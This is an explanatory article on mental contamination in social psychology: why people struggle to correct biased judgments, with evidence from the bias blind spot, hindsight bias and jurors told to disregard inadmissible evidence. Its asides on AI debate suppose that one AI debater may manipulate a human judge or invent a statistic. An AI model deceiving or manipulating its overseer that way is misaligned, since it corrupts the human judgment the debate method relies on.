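# Mental contamination and the conditions for correcting a biased judgment

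## What mental contamination is and what correcting it requires

In social psychology, mental contamination is an unwanted judgment, feeling or act that results from mental processing the person is unaware of or cannot control. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out the idea in a 1994 review, *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction*. They examined how such influences arise and what people do once they suspect one. A teacher who fears that she likes a pupil too much may take a few marks off his essay. Psychologists call this a correction, a deliberate change to a judgment meant to remove an influence the person thinks is illegitimate. Wilson and Brekke argued that a correction works only when several conditions are all met. People often fail to meet at least one because they have little access to their own mental processes and hold mistaken beliefs about how those processes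 work.

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary social judgments, such as impressions of strangers, ratings of teachers, fines and verdicts. The same problem arises in AI debate, a method of supervising AI in which two systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. One debater may tell the judge that the other is manipulating him. Whether this warning helps the judge depends on what a person can do after learning that something is swaying his judgment.

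*Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) gives the example of Ms. Green, a partner in a prestigious law firm who interviews a young African-American lawyer, Mr. Jones, for a post as an associate. She dislikes him at once, finding him arrogant and short of the brilliance she looks for in new recruits. She decides that her impression is accurate and argues against hiring him at a meeting of the partners, but she wonders whether his race influenced her. She can't settle the question by introspection, because people have no access to what Wilson and colleagues call the "recipe" of their impressions, the process that produced them. A fair impression of an arrogant man and a prejudiced impression of a modest one might feel exactly alike to her. If she does decide to think better of Mr. Jones, she must also decide how much better.

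### Unwanted by the person's own standards

In the legal philosophy paper *Exclusionary reasons and mental contamination*, Rocchè quotes the 1994 definition at length. Under that definition, a person's judgment is contaminated when she has a response she does not want because of "mental processing that is unconscious or uncontrollable". The "or" means that the definition also covers someone who knows exactly what is swaying her but cannot stop it.

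Wilson and Brekke considered an influence "unwanted" if the person making the judgment would rather have judged without it, regardless of whether an observer would call the judgment accurate or fair. Ms. Green presumably thinks that race should not affect hiring, so her judgment is contaminated if Mr. Jones's race lowered her opinion of him. A partner who openly held that race should count would be prejudiced and unjust, but his judgment would not be contaminated in this sense, because he would want race to influence it.

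Even a person's own moral reactions can be unwanted in this sense. Rocchè discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that quick intuitions drive most moral judgments and that reasoning mostly justifies them afterward. For example, someone might believe that only harm can justify condemning an act, yet condemn a harmless act because it disgusts her. Her disgust is part of her morality in a broad sense, but by the principles she endorses, it is an unwanted influence on her judgment.

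The framework draws the line here because it deals with people correcting themselves, and people try to remove only influences they regard as illegitimate. An unwanted influence can therefore come from accurate information. Rocchè separates two grounds for ignoring information: it may be wrong, or it may be right but still ought not to count, as with a fact that a colleague passed on in breach of a confidence.

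This definition can be hard to apply, though, because it depends on what a participant would have preferred, and experimenters seldom observe that. They observe ratings and fines, and usually assume the preference. The assumption is safe enough when the influence is a random number, but less safe when it is gossip that might be true. A participant who keeps using the gossip may have failed to remove its influence or may never have wanted to, and only the first case counts as contamination.

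### How contamination differs from not knowing a rule

Wilson and Brekke distinguished contamination from a more familiar source of error, the failure to know or apply a rule of inference. Suppose a sales manager compares one employee who closed three deals out of four with another who closed sixty out of a hundred, and concludes that the first is better. He doesn't know the law of large numbers, by which small samples tend to stray further from the true rate than large ones. He can learn it, then go back to the figures and work the answer out again. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024), a review of 100 experimental studies of ways to reduce bias, includes training in this law among the thinking strategies it lists.

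Ms. Green suspects that the candidate's race biased her impression, but she cannot recompute that impression with race left out. She has no figures to go back to, and there is no rule for inferring from an hour's conversation how brilliant a candidate is.

Research on debiasing, the general name for attempts to reduce errors of judgment, contains a similar division. *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach* describes *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach*

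In a classification by the psychologist Hal Arkes, some errors come from a poor strategy, such as settling for the first acceptable option. For these errors, Arkes suggested raising people's involvement in the task or asking them to justify their choices. Richard Larrick, another researcher on debiasing, pointed out that this can work only if people already know the best strategy, which they probably don't in everyday decisions. Other errors come from association. People who first imagine a particular outcome later judge it more likely than people who did not imagine it, because memories that fit the outcome now come to mind more easily. They may reason well from what they remember, but those memories are a biased sample.

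### Automatic processing and source confusion

Wilson and Brekke divided mental contamination into two kinds. One is source confusion, in which people fail to tell apart two or more causes of their response, and the other is the unwanted results of automatic processing.

Reading a word is an example of automatic processing. *Priming and Contamination*, an essay on how stray ideas affect thought, recommends writing the names of colours on cards in ink of a different colour, such as "Green" in red or "Yellow" in blue, and then trying to say the ink colour aloud. The word's meaning interferes even though the reader knows the cause and wants it to stop, because a literate adult cannot look at a word without reading it.

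Believing may be partly automatic too. In a passage of their 1994 review that appears in Bet On It's *Bias, Assent, and the Psychological Plausibility of Rational Irrationality*, Wilson and Brekke contrast two accounts of how people come to believe things. In the account associated with Descartes, a person who hears "Jason is dishonest" first understands the sentence and then decides whether to accept it. In the one associated with Spinoza, understanding the sentence already involves accepting it, and rejecting it takes a further step. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued for Spinoza's version. Wilson and Brekke class this initial acceptance as an automatic kind of contamination. In their view, it serves people well most of the time, since most of what they perceive is real, but it misleads them when they lack the resources to take the further step.

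Source confusion can also occur in ordinary situations. A woman who has skipped lunch reads a colleague's draft and finds it irritating. Some of the irritation comes from the prose and some from hunger, but she experiences it as one feeling and cannot tell from it how much each contributed. She may know that she is hungry and still blame the draft for all of her annoyance.

Both kinds can occur in a single case. A stereotype may come to Ms. Green's mind automatically, and she may then fail to separate its effect from the effect of what Mr. Jones said.

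Influences also differ in direction. Assimilation is a shift of a judgment towards the context or earlier information. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) cite experiments in which people's ratings of their own happiness and satisfaction drew on life events that the researchers had just brought to mind. Contrast is a shift away from the context, as when a decent flat looks shabby to someone who has just toured a mansion. To correct a judgment, a person has to know which shift has occurred, because correcting for one makes the other worse.

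### The chain of conditions

Wilson and Brekke set out the conditions for a successful correction as a sequence, which Stafford (2016) redrew as a diagram in *The process of mental contamination and mental correction*. The person must notice the unwanted process, want to correct for it, know the direction and size of the bias, and have enough control over her response to adjust it. If any condition isn't met, her judgment stays contaminated, though the result differs depending on which one it is.

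People who don't notice that a judgment is contaminated won't correct it or doubt it. Rocchè describes a study in which judges set a fine for a nightclub that had broken a noise ordinance. Some read about "Club 11866", named after its street address, and others about "Club 58". Those who saw the larger number tended to set higher fines. The judges are unlikely to have suspected that the club's name could influence them. Rocchè argues that people do know that race, sex, religion and looks can bias them, and so may be on guard even without a warning. This is plausible and fits Ms. Green's unease, but the paper offers no experimental evidence for it. *Sources of Mental Contamination* (2000) proposes a different account of noticing, in which contamination is more likely when its source resembles the source of the thing being judged. If so, people should find it easier to mistake a thought for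 part of their own considered view when they came up with it themselves than when a stranger suggested it.

People who notice that a judgment may be biased do not necessarily want to correct it. Ms. Green wonders about her impression, but she has already called it accurate and argued for it in front of her partners, so she has some reason not to change it. More generally, Fasolo and colleagues note that warnings and training depend on people paying attention and being willing to revise their judgments.

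A person's reason for disregarding something also appears to matter. In an experiment by Golding and Hauselt, which Rocchè reports, participants rated how nice a teaching assistant was on a scale from one to ten. A control group heard nothing bad about the assistant. Everyone else heard unflattering remarks from people secretly working for the experimenters. Some then heard that the speaker probably should not have told them, and others that the speaker had been thinking of a different person. Those who learned only that the remarks were indiscreet gave ratings close to those of participants who were never asked to disregard the remarks, and far from the control group's. Those who learned of the mix-up rated the assistant as nicer. An indiscreet remark may still be true, so participants may have seen no reason to disregard it, or they may have been unable to. The ratings alone don't show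 which.

Even if Ms. Green notices the bias and wants to correct it, she has to know its direction and size. Prejudice may have made her too harsh on Mr. Jones, or a wish to avoid prejudice may have made her too kind, in which case he is even less suited to the job than she thinks. She has no unbiased impression to compare with her own, so she must rely on a naive theory of bias, which is her own belief about whether something sways her, in which direction and how strongly. If she is wrong about the direction, her correction will add to the error, and if she is wrong only about the size, she will correct too little or too much.

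*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* gives a different sequence for physicians, who must know the common biases, detect the one at work, decide to intervene and apply a suitable strategy, all without becoming paralysed. This sequence does not include knowing the bias's direction or size, probably because most of the strategies involve going back to the evidence, for instance to review the list of possible diagnoses before settling on one. A doctor who repeats the reasoning does not need to estimate how far off the first attempt was, unlike someone who can only adjust a finished impression up or down.

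Finally, the person has to be able to make the adjustment. Fatigue and distraction are the most obvious obstacles. According to Gilbert, a distracted person takes in "Jason is dishonest" without going on to reject it, and his experiments found that people under mental load had trouble rejecting false statements. The economics blogger who reproduced Gilbert's passage on Bet On It inferred that if rejecting a belief takes effort, people will do it only when the stakes justify it. Motivation and ability would then not be entirely separate conditions, since a task that takes more effort also requires a stronger motive.

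Rest and high stakes may not be enough to correct a biased judgment, however. Rocchè recounts a study by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard in which participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from invented ones and received scores for their performance. The experimenters then told them that the scores were false. Participants with high scores still believed that they would do well at the real task, and those with low scores that they would do badly. One woman had attributed her success to her love of the poetry of Sylvia Plath, who killed herself. Once she knew the score was false, she could have discounted it, but she did not think to discount the explanation it had prompted, which still influenced her judgment.

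Rocchè uses such results to argue against an idea of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz held that people under a legitimate authority may think what they like about the merits of an order, so long as they set their own view aside and act on the order. Rocchè compares this to opening a box, looking inside, closing it and acting as though one had never looked. But a person can sincerely try to do this and believe she has succeeded while what she saw still influences her. She can then defend her decision with reasons that played no part in it. This is source confusion again, because she believes her conclusion rests only on the permitted reasons. Her sincere report that she has set something aside is therefore weak evidence that she has done so.

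### The arithmetic of a correction

A little algebra makes the possible outcomes exact. Let T be the true value, meaning the judgment the person would have reached without the unwanted influence, and let B be the bias. Her judgment is

J = T + B.

She corrects it by subtracting an amount C, which gives

J − C = T + B − C.

The error that remains is B − C. Suppose she is rating a job candidate out of 100.

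| True value T | Bias B | Judgment J | Correction C | Corrected judgment | Remaining error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 70 | 10 | 60 | 0 | Full correction |
| 60 | 10 | 70 | 4 | 66 | +6 | Undercorrection |
| 60 | 10 | 70 | 18 | 52 | −8 | Overcorrection |
| 60 | 10 | 70 | −10 | 80 | +20 | Correction in the wrong direction |
| 60 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 50 | −10 | Unneeded correction |

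Undercorrection and overcorrection are both adjustments in the right direction, but undercorrection is smaller than the bias, while overcorrection is larger and so reverses the sign of the error. Both leave this rater closer to 60 than she was at the start. With C = −10, she believes the influence lowered her rating when it actually raised it, so she adds ten points and doubles her error. In the last row, her initial rating was unbiased, and the correction causes the entire error.

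When does a correction help? It reduces the error if the size of what remains is smaller than the size of the original bias:

|B − C| < |B|.

For a positive bias this means

−B < B − C < B.

Subtracting B from each part gives −2B < −C < 0, and reversing the signs gives

0 < C < 2B.

With a bias of 10, any correction between 0 and 20 improves the judgment. A correction of exactly 20 turns an error of +10 into one of −10, which is just as large, and a larger correction makes the judgment worse. If the bias B is negative, a correction C improves the judgment when 2B < C < 0. If B = 0, the range is empty and any correction makes the judgment less accurate.

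This relaxes one of the conditions in the chain. Removing a bias completely requires knowing its exact size, or luck, but reducing it requires only a correction in the right direction that is less than twice as large as the bias. The second requirement is harder to meet when the bias is small. A fixed correction of 10 points helps only if the bias is greater than 5, so someone who takes off 10 points whenever she feels uneasy will improve judgments that were strongly influenced but make weakly influenced ones worse.

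She sees only J. A rating of 70 could be a true 60 with a bias of 10 or a true 70 with no bias, and she can't tell which from the rating. Subtracting ten points corrects the rating in the first case but makes it wrong in the second, so she needs information from another source.

Many judgments end in a yes or a no, and the size of the error can then be a poor guide to whether the decision is right. If a firm hires anyone who scores 65 or more, a candidate who deserves 60 but is given 70 will be hired by mistake. Subtracting 4 points removes two fifths of the bias, but the candidate is still hired with a score of 66. Subtracting 18 points lowers the score to 52, which is further from 60 than 66 is, but the firm correctly rejects the candidate.

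The model is also sometimes too simple, because it represents the influence as a quantity added to an otherwise sound judgment. People who have imagined an outcome recall a slanted set of memories. Subtracting ten points from their estimate may bring it closer to the right number, but it will not restore the missing memories or give them better grounds for the estimate.

### Why warnings had contradictory effects

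By 1994 researchers had tried to reduce bias by warning people about it or drawing their attention to the biasing information. Wilson and Brekke surveyed this work, and Econlib (2010), an economics site, reproduces their summary. In some studies awareness removed the contamination, but in others people adjusted too little, too much, or not at all. In some experiments on priming, where an earlier task brings an idea to mind, awareness turned assimilation into contrast.

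The chain explains this variety, because a warning usually gives a person only part of what she needs. She learns from it that an influence may be present. If she thinks she is immune, doesn't want to change her answer, or is too busy to act, she makes no correction (C = 0). If she accepts the warning and tries to act on it, she usually still has to guess how large the correction should be. She undercorrects if her guess is too low and overcorrects if it is too high. If her guess happens to match the bias, the experiment appears to show that awareness works.

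On this reading, warnings should work better when they point to a particular error in a task with a known right answer. This fits a study in the review by Fasolo and colleagues, in which experimenters warned people managing stock about the bullwhip effect, a bias in inventory management, and the participants then made better replenishment decisions. The experimenters named the mistake, and people can calculate stock levels, whereas they can't calculate the right first impression of a lawyer.

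The Econlib post takes a more favourable view of the mixed results. It suggests that an economist would be inclined to see undercorrection and overcorrection together as a sign of rationality, apparently because errors on both sides of the truth may cancel out on average. Of the two raters above with a bias of 10, the one who took off 4 is wrong by +6 and the one who took off 18 is wrong by −8, for an average error of −1. Pooling their ratings would therefore remove most of the error, but this doesn't help a candidate who is rated by only one of them. The cancelling also depends on the raters' guesses centring on the real bias, which isn't guaranteed.

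A more serious worry is that the chain fits the mixed results too easily, because some link can explain any effect of a warning after the fact. People who did not adjust their ratings might have been unaware of the bias, unwilling to correct it, unable to correct it, or convinced that it was negligible, and their final ratings look identical in all four cases. The account is useful only if experimenters can measure or change one link at a time and predict what follows, beginning with whether people notice the influence at all.

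## Awareness: noticing that a judgment has been influenced

People can be aware of an influence in more than one sense, but only one leads to a correction. *Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of Joan, who is attracted to Rodger and thinks he speaks eloquently. Suppose she has to mark his speech out of ten and gives it an eight. She knows he is good-looking, so she is aware of the stimulus. She may also know that looks bias people in general through the halo effect, the tendency to judge attractive people as nicer or more able than they are. But she has no reason to change the eight until she believes his looks have raised this mark above what she would have given a plain man for the same speech.

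General knowledge of the halo effect is not enough, because Joan's mark of eight could still be right. She can accept that the effect is real, suspect that half the audience fell for it, and still think that Rodger gave a good speech. She knows that the bias B tends to be above zero across many judges, but she needs to know whether it is above zero in her own mark.

Similarly, if the organisers of an AI debate tell a judge beforehand that debaters sometimes manipulate judges, he learns something about debates in general, but not whether his own judgment has been influenced. If one debater tells him that the other's last speech led him to overrate a piece of evidence, that is a claim about his current judgment, though he still has to decide whether to believe it.

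### Why introspection does not settle the question

The obvious way for Joan to find out is to ask herself why she gave an eight. Wilson's case against relying on such answers goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper he wrote with Richard Nisbett. In one of their experiments, presented as a consumer survey, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked passers-by which was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left.

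When the researchers asked people to explain their choice, nobody mentioned the position in the row of the pair they chose. The researchers then asked directly whether position could have had an effect. Almost everyone denied it, even though they could see where each pair lay and the interviewer had just named the influence.

Position may not have been the immediate cause. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers might have carried over a habit of looking around before choosing, which would favour the last item they looked at. A shopper who worked from left to right, found no difference and settled on the last pair could then deny, with some justification, that its position had influenced her. But any shopper who said she chose a pair for its quality was wrong, because the pairs did not differ in quality.

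Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions from a theory about what usually causes a choice like theirs. People would therefore credit the quality of the stockings rather than their place in the row, which doesn't seem a plausible reason for choosing them. On this account, Joan's report that she marked only the speech is a guess about herself, which a stranger who knew the circumstances might also make. The guess will be right whenever the usual cause is the real one.

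More effort may not help a person notice that a judgment has been influenced. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, contrast the modern view of unconscious processes with Freud's. In Freud's view, people push memories out of consciousness and could in principle recover them. In the modern view, much of perception and judgment is unconscious because of how the mind is built, and people cannot become aware of it through introspection, however long they try.

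In one of their examples, joggers estimate the slope of a hill. After a long run, they give steeper estimates in words, but they can still tilt a board to match the slope accurately. They presumably know that they are tired, but they don't notice the tiredness affecting their estimate. Researchers can find the discrepancy by comparing the two measures, whereas Joan has only one, her eight.

Wilson and Dunn suggest other routes to self-knowledge, such as observing one's own behaviour and considering other people's views, though they see major obstacles to both. Joan could review a year of her marks. If she gave attractive speakers 7.5 on average and the others 6.5, while a panel that heard only sound recordings gave both groups 6.5, she would have good evidence of a bias of about one point, which she could not have got through introspection. But that figure is an average, and Rodger's eight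 may include two points of bias or none.

### The bias blind spot

People who look inward for a bias and don't find one tend to conclude that they are free of it, but they can't look inside anyone else's mind. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross examined how people perceive bias differently in themselves and in others. Scopelliti and colleagues summarise the explanation: people rely on introspection to assess themselves and on behaviour to assess others. Joan doesn't remember Rodger's looks affecting her mark, so she considers it fair. A colleague who watches her praise one handsome speaker after another concludes that she is biased. Psychologists call the tendency to see less bias in oneself than in others the bias blind spot. Naive realism, the belief that one sees the world as it is, makes this favourable view of oneself feel like fact.

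Scopelliti and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure how strongly individuals show the blind spot. Each of its 14 items describes a bias, usually without calling it a bias or an error. Participants rate from 1 to 7 how much they show it themselves and how much the average American does. A person's score is the rating of the average American minus the self-rating, averaged over the 14 items. In the first sample, of 172 people, the mean ratings for the halo effect were 5.89 for the average American and 4.16 for the participants themselves.

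Across five further samples totaling 661 people, the mean score was 1.48 points. About 85% of participants scored above zero by at least a marginally significant amount, and only one scored significantly below zero. Scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.80 between two sittings eight days apart. Every participant read a description of each bias just before rating it, so ignorance that such biases exist can't explain why they saw them mostly in other people.

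Some people who rated themselves less biased than average may have been right. Most people can be less biased than the average if a minority is extremely biased, and Americans who fill in online surveys may differ from Americans in general. But if people with high blind-spot scores were reporting a real advantage, they should have made better decisions. In a sample of 100, scores did not correlate significantly with any of six tests of decision-making, including whether people ignore money already spent and whether they resist irrelevant changes in wording. In other samples, people with larger blind spots did somewhat worse on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. They also reported enjoying hard thinking slightly more, so enjoying it apparently doesn't protect people from the blind spot.

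General self-flattery also doesn't explain the blind spot well. In a study of 156 people, those with higher blind-spot scores rated themselves higher than others did on easy tasks, such as using a computer mouse, but lower on hard ones, such as juggling. Scopelliti and colleagues infer that these people focus on evidence about themselves and neglect that most people find using a mouse easy and juggling hard.

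They also tested whether the blind spot predicts how people use advice. They showed 178 people pictures and dimensions of 30 household objects and asked them to estimate each object's weight. After each estimate, participants saw a figure that they believed came from another participant, and they could then revise their own. The researchers calculated

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

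The result is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. It was 0.164 for people one standard deviation above the mean blind-spot score and 0.223 for people one standard deviation below it. If both groups started at 10 pounds and saw advice of 20, those with the larger blind spot would move to about 11.6 pounds and the others to about 12.2. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and neither group moved far. People also accept advice about the weight of a doll's house more easily than advice that their judgment is biased, so the study may understate how much they would resist being told they are biased.

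In their last study, 297 people read a short article about either trust or the fundamental attribution error, which is the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character and overlook the situation. The article on the error recommended giving more thought to the situation. Everyone then answered nine questions designed to elicit the error. Reading about the error reduced it among people with blind-spot scores below 2.55 but had no significant effect on people above that level. The average score in the larger samples was 1.48, so the people whom the article did not significantly help had unusually large blind spots.

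Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that a large blind spot may be a barrier to correction, but their regression is also consistent with a milder interpretation. Among people who read the article on trust, those with larger blind spots made fewer attribution errors, so their good opinion of themselves was partly justified for this bias. After training, the number of errors hardly varied with blind spot size. People with large blind spots may therefore have gained less from the training partly because they had fewer errors to correct.

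Scopelliti and colleagues mention related research that reduced the blind spot by as much as 39%. Participants worked through scenarios in which they could show the blind spot, then received critical feedback and training. Such feedback gives people evidence from their own behaviour, a kind of evidence they normally use only when judging others.

### Telling people that they are biased, or asking them to check

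In *The smell of bias*, Stapel, Martin and Schwarz (1998) compared two kinds of warning about biased judgment in three studies with 333 undergraduates. The experimenters gave some participants a "blatant" warning, telling them that contextual influences were biasing their judgment and asking them to correct for this, without naming the influence. They gave others a "conditional" warning, asking them to correct only if they felt that something might be biasing them.

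Participants who received the blatant warning corrected their judgments in every condition. Those who received the conditional warning did so when the source of the bias was salient but not when it was subtle. This result closely fits the distinction between general and particular awareness. People given a blatant warning are told that their current judgment is biased, while people given a conditional warning have to find that out themselves, which they seem to manage only when the influence is conspicuous.

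The first author, however, was Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who later admitted to fraud in much of his research. Three committees investigated his work at the universities of Amsterdam, Groningen and Tilburg. Their chairs, Drenth, Levelt and Noort, reported fraud in 55 publications and serious evidence of fraud in ten more. According to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012), the committees concluded that science had failed on a major scale in the circles around Stapel, and that this contributed to the fraud's late discovery.

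*The smell of bias* is not among those 65 publications. It dates from Stapel's Amsterdam years, which Pieter Drenth's committee covered. The committee examined the paper and did not include it among the seven from that period in which it found evidence of fraud.

This falls well short of clearing the paper. Drenth's committee had no original data or research materials for any of the 32 publications it examined, so it could only check the published figures for errors and improbable patterns. It reported "evidence of fraud" only for papers with fairly strong or strong signs, so a paper with slight signs would not have been listed. Stapel said he did not remember committing fraud in Amsterdam, but he described his research practice there as grey, and it included leaving out conditions and variables. If he left out conditions in this paper, a result that held "in every condition" would be weaker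 evidence than it appears.

Stapel's other papers on the same subject can't make up for this. Drenth's committee found evidence of fraud in a 1999 paper by Stapel and Willem Koomen on correction in judgments of people. The Groningen committee established fraud in a 2009 paper by Marcus Maringer and Stapel on how awareness of a prime affects social judgments.

Only part of the result has independent support. Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, varied how likable the source of a persuasive message was. Likability affected people's attitudes when they were not told to correct for bias, but the effect disappeared when the experimenters asked them to remove any bias. An explicit request can therefore start a correction, at least for an influence as easy to suspect as liking the speaker. The request did not make people respond more strongly to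 the quality of the arguments, so they seem to have discounted their liking without weighing the arguments more carefully.

That experiment did not compare salient sources with subtle ones under a conditional warning. The stockings experiment makes it plausible that people miss subtle influences even when prompted, but it did not include a request to correct. The contrast between the two kinds of warning is best treated as a hypothesis until other researchers repeat the comparison. If it holds, a blatant warning starts a correction whether or not the person has detected an influence, so a false one could lead an unbiased person to correct a judgment unnecessarily.

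### When the warning is believed but the information has merged

People can know exactly what to ignore and still fail to ignore it. *The effects of mental contamination on the hindsight bias* (Marks and Arkes, 2010) reports eight experiments on this problem. People show hindsight bias when they learn a fact or an outcome and then overestimate what they would have known without it. To avoid the bias, they have to separate what they learned from everything they already knew and answer as if they had never learned it.

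In the first experiment, participants read an essay containing information about the American Revolutionary War and failed to disregard it when told to. In a companion experiment, the time spent reading the essay made no difference to this failure. Participants successfully disregarded information about obscure details of the War of 1812. A further experiment showed that this information remained available in memory, so they had not simply forgotten it.

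Marks and Arkes attributed the difference to source confusion. They tested this directly by measuring how well participants could distinguish information they had seen from information they had not, and participants did better for the War of 1812 than for the Revolutionary War. Suppose an essay mentions that a French fleet helped trap the British at Yorktown. A reader who already knows something about the Revolution may find the fact familiar but be unable to tell whether she learned it years ago or five minutes ago. If the essay instead names a minor officer from the War of 1812, she can be fairly sure she had never heard of him before.

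In two experiments, Marks and Arkes tested and rejected the alternative explanation that participants were only holding back information because the experimenters had asked them to, rather than setting it aside. In the last experiment, a debiasing technique helped participants discount familiar information as well, so discounting it is difficult but not impossible.

The two wars differ in more than familiarity, so another difference between them could explain the result. Still, the direct test supports source confusion. Participants could also remember the details of 1812 and still keep them out of their answers, so a person does not have to forget something to disregard it.

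People can push a thought out of mind and still be influenced by it. Wilson and Dunn describe an experiment by Neil Macrae and colleagues in which participants tried to avoid stereotypes while writing about a day in the life of a skinhead. Their passages were less stereotypical than those of people who hadn't been told to do this, but afterwards they were quicker to recognise words related to the stereotype and chose to keep a greater distance from a skinhead.

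Believing a warning is thus only the first step in correcting a judgment. Suppose the judge of an AI debate accepts that a debater invented a statistic. If the statistic was new to him and nothing else depended on it, he might be able to set it aside, as Marks and Arkes's participants did with information about the War of 1812. If it matched something he already half believed, the debater's position may still seem plausible to him, and he will have trouble telling how much of that plausibility comes from what he believed before the debate.

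## Motivation and capacity: what jurors do when told to disregard evidence

Someone who accepts that a judgment is biased can correct it only if they want to and have enough attention to spare. Jurors provide the main test of both conditions. When a witness mentions inadmissible evidence, the trial judge usually tells the jury to disregard it rather than start the trial again. The judge has then identified the influence for the jurors, so they don't have to notice it themselves. Like the judge in an AI debate, jurors hear two opposing sides compete to persuade them, but the jurors' warning comes from someone neutral.

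Lawyers have little faith in these instructions. *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (Sklansky, 2013) collects what American judges have written about them. Justice Robert Jackson called the assumption that they work "unmitigated fiction". Judge Learned Hand thought they demanded a mental gymnastic beyond anybody's powers, and an appeals court compared them to telling jurors not to smell a skunk in the jury box. Many jurors may not even try to ignore the evidence, though these judges assumed that they try and fail.

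### Accuracy, obedience and justice

A juror may want to be right about what happened, to obey the rules of the court, or to reach the verdict she thinks just. These motives often lead to the same decision. If the police recorded a phone call in which the defendant seems to confess, but the recording is too poor for anyone to make out the words, a juror with any of these motives would ignore it. The motives can conflict if the recording is clear but the police had no warrant. A juror who wants to be accurate then has good reason to use the confession, because the missing warrant doesn't make it less true. A juror who wants to obey must set it aside. One who wants justice might do either, depending on whether she thinks it worse to free a guilty man or to reward an illegal search.

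Accuracy and justice can conflict too. A juror may be certain that a man gave his dying wife the fatal dose she begged for and still think it unjust to convict him of murder.

The psychologists Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers proposed that jurors mainly want a just verdict, meaning one that convicts people who seem guilty and acquits the rest. Hougham (2011), in *Judicial Instructions and the Juror's Ability to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, gives the example of a murder weapon that police find in the defendant's house during an illegal search. On this view, jurors will use the weapon as evidence whatever the judge says, because it is relevant and they trust it.

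A general wish to be accurate therefore doesn't necessarily lead people to correct a judgment, and may even discourage them from doing so. *Intentionally Biased* (Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019) revisits a classic experiment in which participants learn the answer to a quiz question and then estimate how many other people would get it right. Researchers had treated the resulting overestimates as a failure to ignore the answer. But when Dietvorst and Simonsohn asked participants whether using the answer would make their estimates more accurate, about 70% said yes, so those participants probably weren't trying to ignore it.

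An older experiment with mock jurors, volunteers who decide a simulated case, also suggests that appeals to accuracy have little effect. Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981), in *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts*, showed 288 mock jurors a videotaped trial and collected their verdicts before and after group deliberation. Some heard an instruction that stressed accuracy and others heard one that stressed due process, the legal guarantee of fair procedure, but the emphasis made no difference. Inadmissible evidence changed verdicts when it favored acquittal but not when it favored conviction.

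People adjust their judgments more when someone also asks them to look for a bias. In *The Influence of Instructions to Correct for Bias on Social Judgments* (Khan, Dang and Mack, 2014), 130 female students read a conversation in which a man comments on a woman's mediocre grades. In one version, his remark could be taken as helpful or condescending. Women with traditional views about gender rated him more favourably than women with egalitarian views did. The order reversed among women who had been told that being accurate meant watching for anything that might bias their answers and adjusting for it. The experimenters never mentioned gender, so the women must have decided for themselves what the bias was. The request to look for a bias probably mattered more than the appeal to accuracy, though the experiment did not separate them. Some experimenters pay the judges of AI debates for correct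 answers, which encourages accuracy but does not ask the judges to look for a bias.

A juror who knowingly relies on a true confession she was told to disregard has nothing to correct by her own standards, so her judgment is not contaminated, even if the court would object to her verdict.

### Unreliable evidence and illegal evidence

Kassin and Sommers tested their proposal in 1997 by varying the reason for excluding evidence. About eighty people read a summary of a murder trial in which the evidence was weak. In the control version, 24% voted guilty. The other versions added an intercepted phone call in which the defendant confessed. When the judge admitted the call, 79% voted guilty. When he told jurors to disregard it because it was barely audible, 24% voted guilty, but when he told them to disregard it because the police had obtained it illegally, 55% did.

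The confession raised convictions by 55 percentage points when it was admissible, and 31 of those points remained when it was ruled illegal. Each group had only about twenty people, so these figures are rough, and the exact match between the two groups at 24% is partly luck. Dietvorst and Simonsohn later reproduced the difference between the two reasons for exclusion in a study with 571 participants, and found that wanting to use the information statistically accounted for that difference.

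However, the jurors who heard that the recording was inaudible may not have corrected anything. They had learned that the evidence was weak and could give it less weight. Those who heard that it was illegal had no such reason to discount it, so they had to vote as if they did not know something they still believed.

Sommers and Kassin (2001), in *On the Many Impacts of Inadmissible Testimony*, repeated the comparison and also measured jurors' need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Only jurors high in need for cognition disregarded the unreliable recording but still used the illegal one, so laziness is a poor explanation for their use of the illegal recording. These jurors also seemed to overcorrect when told the recording was unreliable. They thought the defendant was less likely to be guilty than people who had never heard of the recording did.

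If jurors use forbidden evidence because they want to, it should be possible to talk them out of it. Dietvorst and Simonsohn had the trial judge explain what would follow if courts allowed searches without a warrant, and guilty votes dropped. Chicago Booth's *You Can't Ignore What You Already Know* adds that more detailed explanations had a larger effect. In another experiment, Dietvorst and Simonsohn asked people whether they would use the correct answer to a question to predict how somebody else would answer it, then gave the answer to a random half. Only those who had said they would use it showed hindsight bias.

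These results support Dietvorst and Simonsohn's view that people can often ignore information when they want to, but a verdict is weak evidence of whether a juror's belief has changed. A juror who hears about the dangers of warrantless searches may remain certain that the defendant did it and vote to acquit because she now thinks a conviction would be wrong. She has followed the rule even though the confession still influences her belief. That may be enough in a trial, but the judge of an AI debate has to decide which answer is true, so he can't separate what he believes from what he ought to decide.

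### How much influence survives an instruction

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) is a meta-analysis of 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Across 175 tests, inadmissible evidence moved verdicts in the direction it favoured, and telling jurors to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. Giving jurors a reason for the ruling could increase compliance. When a judge admitted evidence over a lawyer's objection, the dispute seemed to make jurors pay more attention to that evidence.

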